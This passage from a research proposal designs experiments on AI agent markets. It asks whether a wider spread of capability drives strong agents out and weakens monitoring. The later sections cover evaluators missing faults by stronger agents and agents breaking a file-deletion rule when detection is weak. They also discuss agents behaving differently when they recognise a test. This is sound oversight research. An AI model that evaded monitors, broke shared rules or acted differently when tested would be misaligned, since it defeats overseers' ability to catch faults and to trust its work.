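AI-Work could supply much of the software, with some changes. Sellers would need to know their own success rates and have the option to leave. Training would have to be removed because it changes capability. It also triggers a benchmark test that updates an agent's public reputation, which would reveal capability in the markets where it is meant to be hidden. Chiu and colleagues used a formula in their main runs, but they also built a version in which models produce actual solutions for an evaluator to score, which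 would suit this experiment better.

### Outcomes and rival explanations

The main outcome is the share of strong sellers (those with a success rate above 70%) still trading in the last ten rounds. Researchers would also record the success rate of the work sold and how steeply price rises with a seller's success rate. In the disclosed markets, each extra percentage point of success rate should raise the price by 1.2 points. In the hidden markets, a seller's success rate should not affect the price. If it does, buyers have found some way to recognise good sellers.

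Several other mechanisms could lower quality or price in the wide hidden markets, but each leaves a different pattern.

| Explanation | Strong sellers in wide hidden markets | Quality delivered | Result that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection | Leave more often than weak ones | Falls when hidden | No fall if every seller gets the same payment for leaving |
| Buyers dislike risk | May leave after the price drops | May fall when hidden | Opening offers are already lower than in narrow markets |
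| Sellers cut corners | Stay | Falls below sellers' tested ability | The same seller does worse work when hidden |
| Buyers lose the chance to pick the best | Stay | Unchanged when hidden, higher when disclosed | Disclosure helps although nobody has left |
| Tasks depend on one another | Stay | Falls whether hidden or disclosed | No fall on separate tasks |

The loss of choice is the easiest of these to mistake for adverse selection. In the first section's example, labels helped the principal by 16 points more with the wide group than with the narrow one. The hypothesis predicts the same pattern for the difference between hidden and disclosed markets, but no agent had left in the example. The experiment avoids this confusion by having more buyers than sellers, so that even weak sellers find work when buyers can see their success rates.

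Another useful control pays every seller 70 points for leaving, whatever its ability. Buyers should then offer 84 in both the narrow and wide hidden markets, and all sellers should stay. If quality still falls in the wide markets, something other than adverse selection is responsible.

### Keeping other differences out

Mixing strong and weak models would widen the spread of capability, but it would also change much else. Models from different providers bargain differently, so if the market with the wider spread also had more of one company's models, its prices could differ for that reason alone. Prompts matter too. Liang and Xu cite a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which 286 people wrote prompts for 182,812 negotiations. It pointed to prompt strategy as central to the results.

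The cleanest solution is to use separate models for trading and for doing the work. One model, with the same prompt for every seller, makes all the sellers' offers and decisions. Another does tasks that it almost always gets right, and the researchers replace some of its answers with plausible wrong ones to give each seller its assigned success rate. Sellers then differ only in how often their work is correct and in what they receive if they leave the market. They also can't reduce their effort, which rules out moral hazard.

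Such a market is artificial, so a second version should use real models to do the work. Each model family would supply the same number of sellers to the narrow and wide markets, with the same average success rate, and the trading model would stay the same. Researchers would also fix the cost of doing a job, because otherwise the wide markets could contain both the cheapest and the most expensive models.

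The researchers set how much good agents gain by leaving, so the experiment can't show whether such agents have better alternatives in practice. It can only show that dispersion causes adverse selection when they do.

### Three tests from insurance and lending

Operators of real models can cut computing power after winning a job, so selection and moral hazard can both lower quality. Economists who study insurance and credit have faced this problem for decades.

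The oldest of the three tests is based on the idea that people who know they are high risk buy more insurance. Among customers who look the same to the insurer, those with more cover should therefore have more accidents. Chiappori and Salanie (2000) developed a test of this positive correlation in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*. Cohen and Siegelman (2010), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, explain that it uses one equation to predict a customer's cover and another to predict their accidents, both from everything the insurer knows. If customers with more cover than predicted also have more accidents than predicted, customers know or do something that the insurer can't see. A simpler version groups customers by their visible traits and checks whether cover and accidents are independent within each group.

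A flat fee, paid whether or not the work is right, is the equivalent of full insurance cover for an agent's operator. An operator that knows its agent is weak should prefer a flat fee to payment on success. Suppose 200 agents have identical listings, and half choose each contract. If 30 of the 100 flat-fee agents and 18 of the 100 paid on success produce at least one serious fault, the chi-square statistic is 3.95. This is just above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level, so it would count as evidence that contract choice and serious faults are correlated.

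A correlation between flat fees and faults would not be evidence of adverse selection specifically, because a flat fee also gives operators less reason to take care. The correlation can also be spurious if buyers know something that the researchers don't. This is easier to avoid with AI buyers, since researchers can record every word the buyers read. Cohen and Siegelman point out that drivers with a low deductible (the part of a loss they pay themselves) can claim for small accidents that others can't. Similarly, buyers who pay only for success have more reason to report faults, so researchers should look for faults themselves, in the same way under both contracts.

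Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen (2010), in *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices*, compare people offered the same insurance contract at different prices. Selection is adverse if the people who still buy at a higher price cost more to insure on average, and advantageous if they cost less. More generous cover can't explain the difference, because all the buyers compared have the same cover. The method needs price differences unrelated to customers' traits. Einav and colleagues found these at Alcoa, an aluminium company where employees in similar jobs but different divisions faced different prices for the same health plans.

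In an agent market, researchers would vary the fee and test the agents whose sellers accept it. With a wide spread in capability, two thirds of the sellers in the example accept 80 points, and their agents' average success rate is 60%. At 100 points, all the sellers accept and the average rises to 70%, so the agents added at the higher fee average 90%. Selection is adverse because the higher fee attracts better agents. With a narrow spread, every seller accepts 80 points, and raising the fee to 100 leaves the average at 70%.

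This test can also measure how much harm selection does. Einav and colleagues detected adverse selection at Alcoa but estimated that it cost just under $10 per employee a year, about 3% of the possible gain from insurance. The subsidy needed to remove that loss would have cost society about five times what society gained from it. The researchers stress that the estimate applies only to the population they studied, but it shows why a significant slope alone does not justify intervention.

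This adaptation is worse than the insurance test at separating selection from effort. Customers pay the price of insurance, whereas operators receive the fee for their agents' work and may work harder to keep a customer who pays well. Better work at a higher fee could then reflect more effort as well as better agents.

### Separating selection from effort

Karlan and Zinman (*Observing Unobservables*, 2009) solved a similar problem by randomising interest rates twice. A South African lender sent loan offers at randomly chosen rates to 57,533 former clients. Once a loan officer had approved the clients who applied, 41% of them learned that their actual rate would be lower than the one in the letter. Clients who accepted different rates but ended up with the same one had the same incentive to repay, so any difference in their repayment came from selection. Incentives explained any difference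 in repayment between clients who accepted the same rate but ended up with different ones.

Of the 4,348 clients who borrowed, those who had accepted higher rates defaulted more in all eight of Karlan and Zinman's analyses, but the difference was never statistically significant. Incentives had a clearer effect. Borrowers whom the lender told they would keep their low rate on future loans if they repaid on time defaulted 13 to 21% less than average. All the clients had good repayment records, so the lender may have known too much about them for selection to matter much.

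In an experiment with agents, researchers would offer sellers randomly chosen fees, then unexpectedly pay more to some of those who accepted a low fee. The figures below are invented.

| Fee offered | Fee paid | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 45% |
| 60 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 70% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 25 percentage points. Five of these points come from effort, because the groups in the top two rows accepted the same offer. The other 20 come from selection, because the groups in the bottom two rows received the same fee.

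A surprise raise works only once on an agent that remembers it. Karlan and Zinman checked that the hidden rates had no effect on who applied, and the same check would show whether sellers had learned to expect a raise. If the operator's decisions are automated too, researchers can also copy a seller after it accepts and run it once at each fee, which lenders can't do with borrowers. This measures the effect of effort within the same agent.

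Karlan and Zinman acknowledge that their method can't separate people who are risky by nature from people who expect to make little effort. Both groups may be drawn to the same offer, or their effects may offset each other. For agents, a capability test at full effort before the market opens can help separate the two. An agent that scores 90% on the test but delivers 60% in the market is performing below its tested capability, unlike one that scores 60% on both.

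### How advantageous selection can mask the effect

A correlation test can find no link between cover and risk even when hidden information affects who takes part. Finkelstein and McGarry, in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, found this in American long-term care insurance. Some people bought it because they knew they were likely to need care, while others had a strong taste for insurance and turned out to be lower risk than insurers expected. Overall, people with more cover were no riskier than the rest. An earlier version, *Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium*, reports that cautious people were more likely to have the insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home.

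Something similar could happen in a registry if careful operators build better agents and also keep them listed for publicity, even when the price is poor. Suppose there are 200 agents, half from careful operators and half from casual ones, and buyers can't tell which operators are careful.

| Operator | Strong agents that stay | Weak agents that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49 of 70 (70%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
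| Casual | 6 of 30 (20%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| All | 55 of 100 (55%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Strong agents are 20 percentage points less likely to stay than weak ones under either kind of operator, but the overall figures show no difference. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly reject adverse selection, even though the low price drives strong agents out of both groups. The market experiment avoids this problem by giving all sellers the same instructions and setting their outside payments directly. In a real registry, researchers would need separate information on operators' motives, such as whether they also sell the agent elsewhere.

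The correlation can be missing for reasons other than masking. Cohen and Siegelman's review found it in some insurance markets but not in others. It notes that customers may have no useful private information or may fail to use it, and that insurers may predict risk better than customers can. Operators who have never tested the agents they sell could be in the same position as these customers.

### How many markets the experiment needs

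The model predicts that every strong seller leaves the wide hidden markets. Real agents will probably respond less sharply, so the experiment should be able to detect a much smaller effect, such as a fall in the share of strong sellers still trading from 80% to 70%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test at the 5% level. If sellers' decisions were independent, the number of strong sellers needed in each arm (the narrow or the wide markets) would be

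$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3}\right)^2}{(0.8 - 0.7)^2} \approx 293.$$

But sellers in the same market face the same prices, so one departure tends to go with others. If each market has $k$ strong sellers and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (k - 1)\rho.$$

Half of the 40 sellers in each market are strong, so $k$ is 20. With a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and each arm needs about 850 strong sellers, or 43 markets. If we wrongly treated the sellers as independent, we would plan for only 15 markets per arm.

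Doubling the number of strong sellers per market to 40 reduces the number of markets needed per arm only from 43 to 36. Extra rounds in the same market also add less than they seem to, because they share a history. The within-market correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot, and a value of 0.3 would raise the requirement to 99 markets per arm.

These numbers are enough to compare narrow and wide markets when capability is hidden. To support the full hypothesis, researchers must also show that the fall is smaller when capability is disclosed, which means comparing two differences, each with its own random error. Detecting a 10-point gap between those differences takes about twice as many markets per arm, and four arms instead of two. This raises the total from 86 markets to about 344, with 13,760 sellers.

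Researchers can reduce the number of markets needed by using software to run matched sets of four, with the same tasks, buyers and starting conditions, changing only the spread and the disclosure. If the results within a set have a correlation of 0.5, the total halves to about 172 markets. But if one model makes all the trading decisions, the result applies only to that model, however many markets they run, and they need to repeat the experiment with others.

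### Evidence from real agent markets

Field data from agent registries could show whether good agents have better alternatives. The listings don't record reliability, and nobody can test an agent after it has gone, so researchers would have to buy work anonymously from every listing at regular intervals and then see which agents disappear.

A count of listings would also miss the silent model swaps that Mittal warns about, which remove a strong agent but leave its listing in place. The tests should therefore treat a lasting drop in an agent's success rate as a possible departure. They can't always show why the rate dropped, because the operator may have changed the model to save money or made a bad update.

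Comparing categories of work within a registry gives weaker evidence. Contract review might have both a wider spread of capability and more departures than data cleaning, but it might also be harder, newer or less profitable, and any of these could cause the departures.

Repeated records can help separate hidden differences between agents from changes in effort. Abbring, Chiappori and colleagues (2005), in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Insurance*, studied French car insurance, where premiums rise 25% after an accident and fall 5% after a year without one. Each accident makes the next one more expensive, so drivers who respond to incentives should become more careful after an accident. Abbring and colleagues found no sign of this in 79,684 contracts.

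The same reasoning could apply to a registry that raises an operator's deposit after each fault. Suppose two agents each have one fault in four months, the first agent in month one and the second in month four. If each agent's fault rate is constant, the two records are equally likely. If operators take more care after a fault because the next one would cost them more, records with an early fault and three clean months should be more common than records with a late fault. A secret change of model would undermine this comparison because the agent's fault rate would no longer be constant. Even if effort doesn't explain the faults, that doesn't prove adverse selection, since operators may know no more about their agents than buyers do.

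A model router, a service that chooses a model for each request, could provide better data because it can compare many models on similar work. It could also show quality scores to some users and not others. But if all users buy from the same sellers, the sellers respond to total demand and can't withdraw a strong model from one group only. The router would have to randomise which types of task show scores, so that a seller could withdraw from one type and stay in another. Even then, a seller that charges the same price everywhere and has spare capacity may have no reason to withdraw.

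Changes in disclosure rules come closest to the experiment. A registry could draw lots to decide which categories of work publish test results first. If it started with the categories that had the most complaints, some of them might have recovered even without publication. Suppose that after six months, publication has raised the share of strong agents still listed by 10 percentage points in categories with a wide spread of capability and by 1 point in those with a narrow spread. The 9-point difference would support the hypothesis that wider dispersion causes adverse selection, provided that the work sold also improved.

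New model versions can suddenly widen the spread of capability, but they usually change the average too. If every agent in a registry succeeds 80% of the time and half of the operators upgrade to a model that succeeds 90% of the time, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 5 points and the mean from 80 to 85%. Comparing the registry before and after the release would mix the two effects. It would be better to compare registries that verify the model version with registries that don't, when the same release reaches both. If operators upgrade at the same rate in each, the average changes by the same amount, and strong agents should leave more often where buyers can't see who has upgraded.

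## What experiments would show that dispersion weakens governance and detection?

The market experiment varies the spread of capability while holding its average fixed. An experiment on governance can do the same with groups of agents. Detection takes two steps, because an evaluator checks one piece of work at a time and so faces a capability gap rather than a spread. Researchers would measure how detection changes with the capability of the evaluator and the agent, then test what that means for a group with mixed abilities. The hypothesis for the first step is:

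*With the tasks, the evaluator's access and the rate of false alarms held fixed, an evaluator detects a smaller share of an agent's faults as the agent becomes more capable.*

The claim that dispersion weakens detection fails if the detection rates for the weakest and strongest agents differ by no more than a margin the researchers chose beforehand, such as 5 percentage points.

### A grid of evaluators and agents

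Suppose ten models of increasing capability each act as both agent and evaluator, which gives 100 pairs. Every agent does the same data-cleaning jobs. Some results contain one fault at a known place, and the others are sound. Every evaluator sees the job, the original files and the result, and has to decide whether there is a fault. A detection counts only if the evaluator also points to the right place.

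The location matters because supposedly sound work may contain other faults. *Time to REFLECT* checked that each original lacked the fault about to be planted in it, but not that it was free of other faults, so a judge that marked an original down could have been right.

Holding access fixed includes having every evaluator read the work in the same way. In the same study, GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults rose from 37% to 56% when it scored individual steps instead of the whole record. If only the strongest evaluators worked step by step, the experiment would overstate their ability.

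In the closest existing experiment, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then each model checked the answers of all 15. The models caught a much smaller share of wrong answers when stronger models had written them. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but the answers were much shorter than an agent's work with tools, and the rate of false alarms varied between pairs of answering and checking models.

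Pairs of agents and evaluators from the same model family need to be analyzed separately. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that models better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. If one company supplied both the strongest agents and the strongest evaluators in the grid, a family effect could be mistaken for an effect of capability.

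### Separating the gap from the level

The analysis can borrow from educational testing. In the Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes, the log-odds of a correct answer equal a person's ability minus the question's difficulty. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Extended versions add terms for other influences. Here, the chance $P$ that an evaluator detects fault $i$ would follow

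$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu + aE - bA + cX - d_i,$$

where $E$ and $A$ are the capabilities of the evaluator and the agent, $X$ is the evaluator's access, $d_i$ is how hard the fault is to find, and $\mu$ is a constant. Access is the same throughout the main grid, so researchers would repeat part of it without the original files to estimate $c$.

The gap is the difference between $E$ and $A$, so no analysis can estimate separate effects for the evaluator, the agent and the gap. Any two of these determine the third. But researchers can test whether only the gap matters, which requires the two coefficients to be equal and opposite, or $a = b$. Rewriting the equation shows why:

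$$aE - bA = a(E - A) - (b - a)A.$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, detection gets worse as both sides improve together. The table gives an invented example with faults of average difficulty. In this example, evenly matched models that score 140 detect half of each other's faults. Capability is in units of 10 points.

| Evaluator's score | Agent's score | Agent's lead | Detection if $a = b = 1$ | Detection if $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ |
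|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 140 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 140 | 150 | 10 | 27% | 27% |
| 150 | 150 | 0 | 50% | 38% |
| 150 | 160 | 10 | 27% | 18% |

An experiment with a single evaluator at 140 would produce only the first two rows, where the two versions agree. If pairs with the same gap have different detection rates, as in the last column, then the claim that only the gap matters is false, and upgrading evaluators as fast as agents would not be enough to keep detection steady.

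The capability scores have to come from a separate test. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that shifting or stretching the ability scale of such a model doesn't change how well it fits the data. If researchers inferred the capability of evaluators and agents from the detection results, they could stretch one scale until $a$ equalled $b$. Using the same models as both evaluators and agents, with the same scores from the separate test, prevents this.

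Engels and colleagues came close to this test with four oversight games. In all four, performance rose with general capability at different rates for overseers and their opponents, which is evidence against the idea that only the capability gap between them matters. But the ratings were based on wins and losses, without holding the false-alarm rate fixed.

The equation may also be too simple because it treats $a$ as constant, whereas the benefit of a better evaluator may depend on the agent. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage as a checker over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank when stronger models wrote the answers. Directly comparing pairs with the same gap avoids relying on the equation.

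### Comparing evaluators at the same rate of false alarms

An evaluator can detect more faults simply by flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the ability to tell faulty work from sound work ($d'$) from the threshold for flagging it ($c$). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right).$$

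Here $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $c$ means the evaluator needs more evidence before it flags anything.

Suppose a firm replaces its evaluator and the detection rate rises from 60 to 80%.

| Evaluator | Faults flagged | Sound work flagged | $d'$ | $c$ | Faults flagged if false alarms are 10% |
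|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 60% |
| New | 80% | 24% | 1.55 | −0.07 | 60% |

The new evaluator is barely better than the old one at distinguishing faulty work from sound work. The firm could have achieved almost the same result by instructing the old one to flag more work.

The way agents present their work can shift the threshold too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five evaluator models judge restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account, brief or detailed, of how the assistant had supposedly checked them, and others came with none. The evaluators caught over 99% of the errors with or without an account. But as the account grew more detailed, one evaluator's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of the two most advanced evaluators hardly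 changed. In a grid, stronger agents might write longer accounts of their work, so researchers should remove these accounts or put them all in the same format.

False alarms also complicate the results of Zhou and colleagues. The checkers accepted correct answers more often when a stronger model wrote them, so false alarms fell along with detection. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B wrongly rejected 20% of the weaker model's correct answers and 2% of the stronger model's. Most of the drop in detection from 68% to 17% would then be due to a higher threshold for rejecting answers, and lowering the threshold until false alarms returned to 20% would raise detection of the stronger model's errors to 60%. If it instead wrongly rejected 10% of the stronger model's correct answers, the same adjustment would raise detection to only 30%. An operator that left the threshold unchanged would miss the same number of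 errors in either case, but lowering it would catch many more of them in the first case.

To compare pairs at the same false-alarm rate, researchers can ask evaluators how confident they are that the work is faulty. Each level of confidence can serve as a threshold, so one set of ratings gives several combinations of detection and false-alarm rates (*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, 2026). Changing the prompt is less reliable. According to *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a stricter prompt may move the threshold, make the judge less discerning, or both, and a claim that the judge's ability is unchanged needs a test showing that any difference is small, not just a failure to find one.

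Each agent also needs its own threshold. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, corrected judges' verdicts on new versions of coding agents using error rates measured on the previous version. This increased the error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

### Planted faults and real ones

If researchers plant the same fault in every agent's work, differences in detection can't come from differences between faults. The coefficient $b$ would therefore show only whether a fault is harder to spot when a more capable agent has done the surrounding work. To test whether the kinds of faults that more capable agents make are also harder to spot, a second grid should use faults that the agents made themselves.

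*DataTrace* (2026), a test in which models trace a data problem to its cause, compared planted faults with ten real incidents. GPT-5 did best on both, followed by GPT-5-mini and then GPT-4o-mini, although three models would keep the same order by chance one time in six. The two sets shared essentially no fault types. Nearly all the real incidents were logic errors that produced no error message. GPT-5 found the cause of 70% of the real incidents and 43% of the planted faults. Planted faults may therefore be good enough to rank evaluators but not to predict how many real faults they will catch.

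Researchers can measure how well planted faults cover real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplications in which a model had made a mistake, cut each one off just before the mistake, and generated 10,000 artificial errors for the next step. The model's own error was nearly always among them. Exact matching works for multiplication because each step has a limited number of plausible wrong results. An exact match would be rare in a written report, so people would have to judge whether two faults were of the same kind.

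Real faults have the opposite weakness, because someone has to decide which work is faulty. Li studied 35 versions of a coding agent on the same 250 software problems, using the software's own tests to decide which solutions worked. On a given problem, judges wrongly accepted failed solutions more often when a more capable agent had written them. A follow-up with eight versions of another agent found the same pattern on the same problems. In the follow-up, the gap between how often judges accepted working and failed solutions also narrowed as capability rose. This suggests that judges were worse at telling more capable agents' working solutions from their failed ones, not just more willing to accept them, though the gap can also narrow when judges accept nearly everything or nearly nothing.

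Mistakes in the tests could produce some of this pattern. Suppose the tests reject 5% of correct solutions, and a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. An agent that solves 40 of 100 problems has 62 recorded failures, 2 of which are actually correct, and the judge appears to accept 22% of its failures. An agent that solves 80 has 24 recorded failures, 4 of which are actually correct, and the judge appears to accept 33%. Detection therefore seems worse for the stronger agent, even though the judge is equally accurate on both agents' solutions. Li acknowledges that the tests are imperfect and that independent human review has not yet been done.

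### When stronger agents make fewer but harder faults

A stronger agent usually succeeds on easy tasks, so most of its mistakes are on hard ones. It may also make subtler mistakes than a weaker agent on the same tasks.

| Jobs | Weaker agent's faults | Detected | Stronger agent's faults | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents fail | 100 | 65 (65%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Only the weaker agent fails | 200 | 175 (88%) | 0 | – |
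| All | 300 | 240 (80%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The detection rate is 30 percentage points lower for the stronger agent. Half of this difference comes from the mix of jobs. The other half remains on jobs where both agents fail, and only this half shows that the stronger agent's faults are harder to find. The evaluator still misses fewer faults in total from the stronger agent (50) than from the weaker one (60), so a lower detection rate doesn't mean more bad work gets through.

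Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by measuring detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and the steep fall remained. They found that weaker models more often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tended to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. If newer models correct their obvious mistakes as they work, an evaluator sees only the mistakes they missed.

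Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, for example by working more carefully than usual. If stronger agents recognise tests more often, the grid would misrepresent how faults change with capability. Experimenters can reduce this problem by drawing the jobs from ordinary work and removing signs of an experiment.

### From a gap to a spread

Even if stronger agents are harder to check, a wider spread of capability doesn't necessarily lower average detection. Suppose an evaluator detects 80% of the faults of an agent with average capability. If the log-odds of detection are 1.5 higher for a weaker agent and 1.5 lower for a stronger one, the evaluator detects 95% of the weaker agent's faults and 47% of the stronger agent's, so the average falls to 71%. But if the evaluator detects only 20% of the average agent's faults, the same spread raises the average to 29%. Under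 this model, dispersion lowers average detection when the evaluator detects more than half of the average agent's faults and raises it when the evaluator detects less than half.

The number of faults each agent makes also matters. If the weaker agent in the first case makes three times as many faults as the stronger one, the evaluator catches 83% of all faults, which is more than in a group with no spread. Researchers should therefore have the same evaluator check work from groups with the same mean capability but narrow or wide spreads, and report both the average detection rate per agent and the share of all faults detected. The claim that dispersion weakens detection fails if neither measure is lower in the wide groups.

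### Groups under one rule

The hypothesis for governance is:

*With mean capability fixed, a group with a wider spread breaks a shared rule more often, and is less likely to recover after violations rise.*

Suppose each group has 20 data-cleaning agents, which must delete a client's files after every job. As in the earlier example, complying uses 20% of an agent's resources, and an agent that gets caught violating the rule loses half of its resources. The researchers record every violation themselves.

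The agents monitor one another in half the groups, and outsiders monitor them in the other half. The outsiders should be copies of the same models with the same access, so that the only difference is that no outside monitor can be a violator. The researchers also choose at random which agents start out breaking the rule, because otherwise the groups with a wide range of capability might begin with more of their strongest agents as violators.

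Johnson changed the composition of groups one feature at a time and reused the same random starting conditions to compare groups with and without factions. This method would be useful for testing the effects of dispersion on governance and detection, though Johnson's agents had no rule or monitors. In the main runs, the GPT-2 models all began inclined to follow their own forecasts and the Pythia models inclined to go against them, so the effects of model and disposition were hard to separate. Engels and colleagues note that their Mafia game, which always had a single hidden enemy, might give different results with several enemies or with players of unequal ability. Reid and colleagues list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps in method that hold back controls.

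Two groups can have the same mean and standard deviation of capability while their strongest agents face very different chances of detection. In the earlier Elo example, breaking the rule pays if the chance of detection is below 40%. A group with one agent rated 1,160 and four rated 960 has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 80, as does a group with one agent rated 840 and four rated 1,040. Breaking the rule pays for the strongest agent in the first group, who faces a 24% chance of detection, but not for the strong agents in the second, who face about 43%. Researchers should include both kinds of group to test whether the spread itself matters or only the best agent's lead.

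Experiments also need to count false accusations, because a monitor that accuses nearly everyone removes the reason to comply. If monitors catch 90% of violators but also sanction 70% of compliant agents, a violator keeps 55% of its resources on average and a compliant agent only 52%. If they catch 60% of violators and sanction 10% of compliant agents, a violator keeps 70% and a compliant agent 76%, so the monitors that catch fewer violators deter violations better.

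### Testing for a tipping point

In Mohseni's model, monitoring by peers creates a tipping point in the share of violators. If a wide spread of capability lowered detection from 80% to 50%, the tipping point would fall from 50% to 20%. If the effect were gradual instead, all groups with the same spread of capability would end up with the same share of violators, whatever share they started with. The table compares the two predictions, using invented shares for the gradual effect. The comparison assumes that each strategy becomes more common in proportion to what it earns. Researchers can arrange this by changing agents' instructions after every round without changing their capability.

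| Violators at the start | Tipping point, narrow | Tipping point, wide | Gradual effect, narrow | Gradual effect, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 15% |

The tipping point explanation is wrong if groups with the same spread end up at the same level of violations from every starting point. It also predicts that outside monitors with the same detection rates would bring violations to zero in all these groups. The claim that dispersion weakens governance is wrong if narrow and wide groups behave alike throughout, provided some of them started between the two tipping points. This range can be small. If detection fell only to 71%, as in the example with one evaluator, the tipping point would move from 50% to 44%, and a group of 20 would have to start with exactly 9 violators to show the difference. Researchers should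 therefore measure detection before they choose the starting shares of violators.

The experiment also has to run long enough, because the share of violators could look stable at first. In the model, a wide group that starts with 30% violators has only 34% after five rounds, but 60% after 20 and 87% after 30. A narrow group with the same start has less than 1% after 20 rounds.

Chance could determine whether a small group near the tipping point collapses, so each condition needs many groups, and their average would be a poor summary. An average of 50% violators could mean that every group is half violators or that half the groups have collapsed, and only the second pattern suggests a tipping point.

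A final test is to replace the models in a wide group, after some rounds, with models of nearly equal capability, keeping the mean capability and each agent's instructions the same. If the effect is gradual, violations should fall to the level of the narrow groups whenever the swap happens. If there is a tipping point, they should fall that far only if the swap happens early enough. In the example, the wide group has 48% violators after 15 rounds, just below the narrow group's tipping point of 50%, so it would slowly recover. After 20 rounds it has 60%, and narrowing the spread would no longer help.
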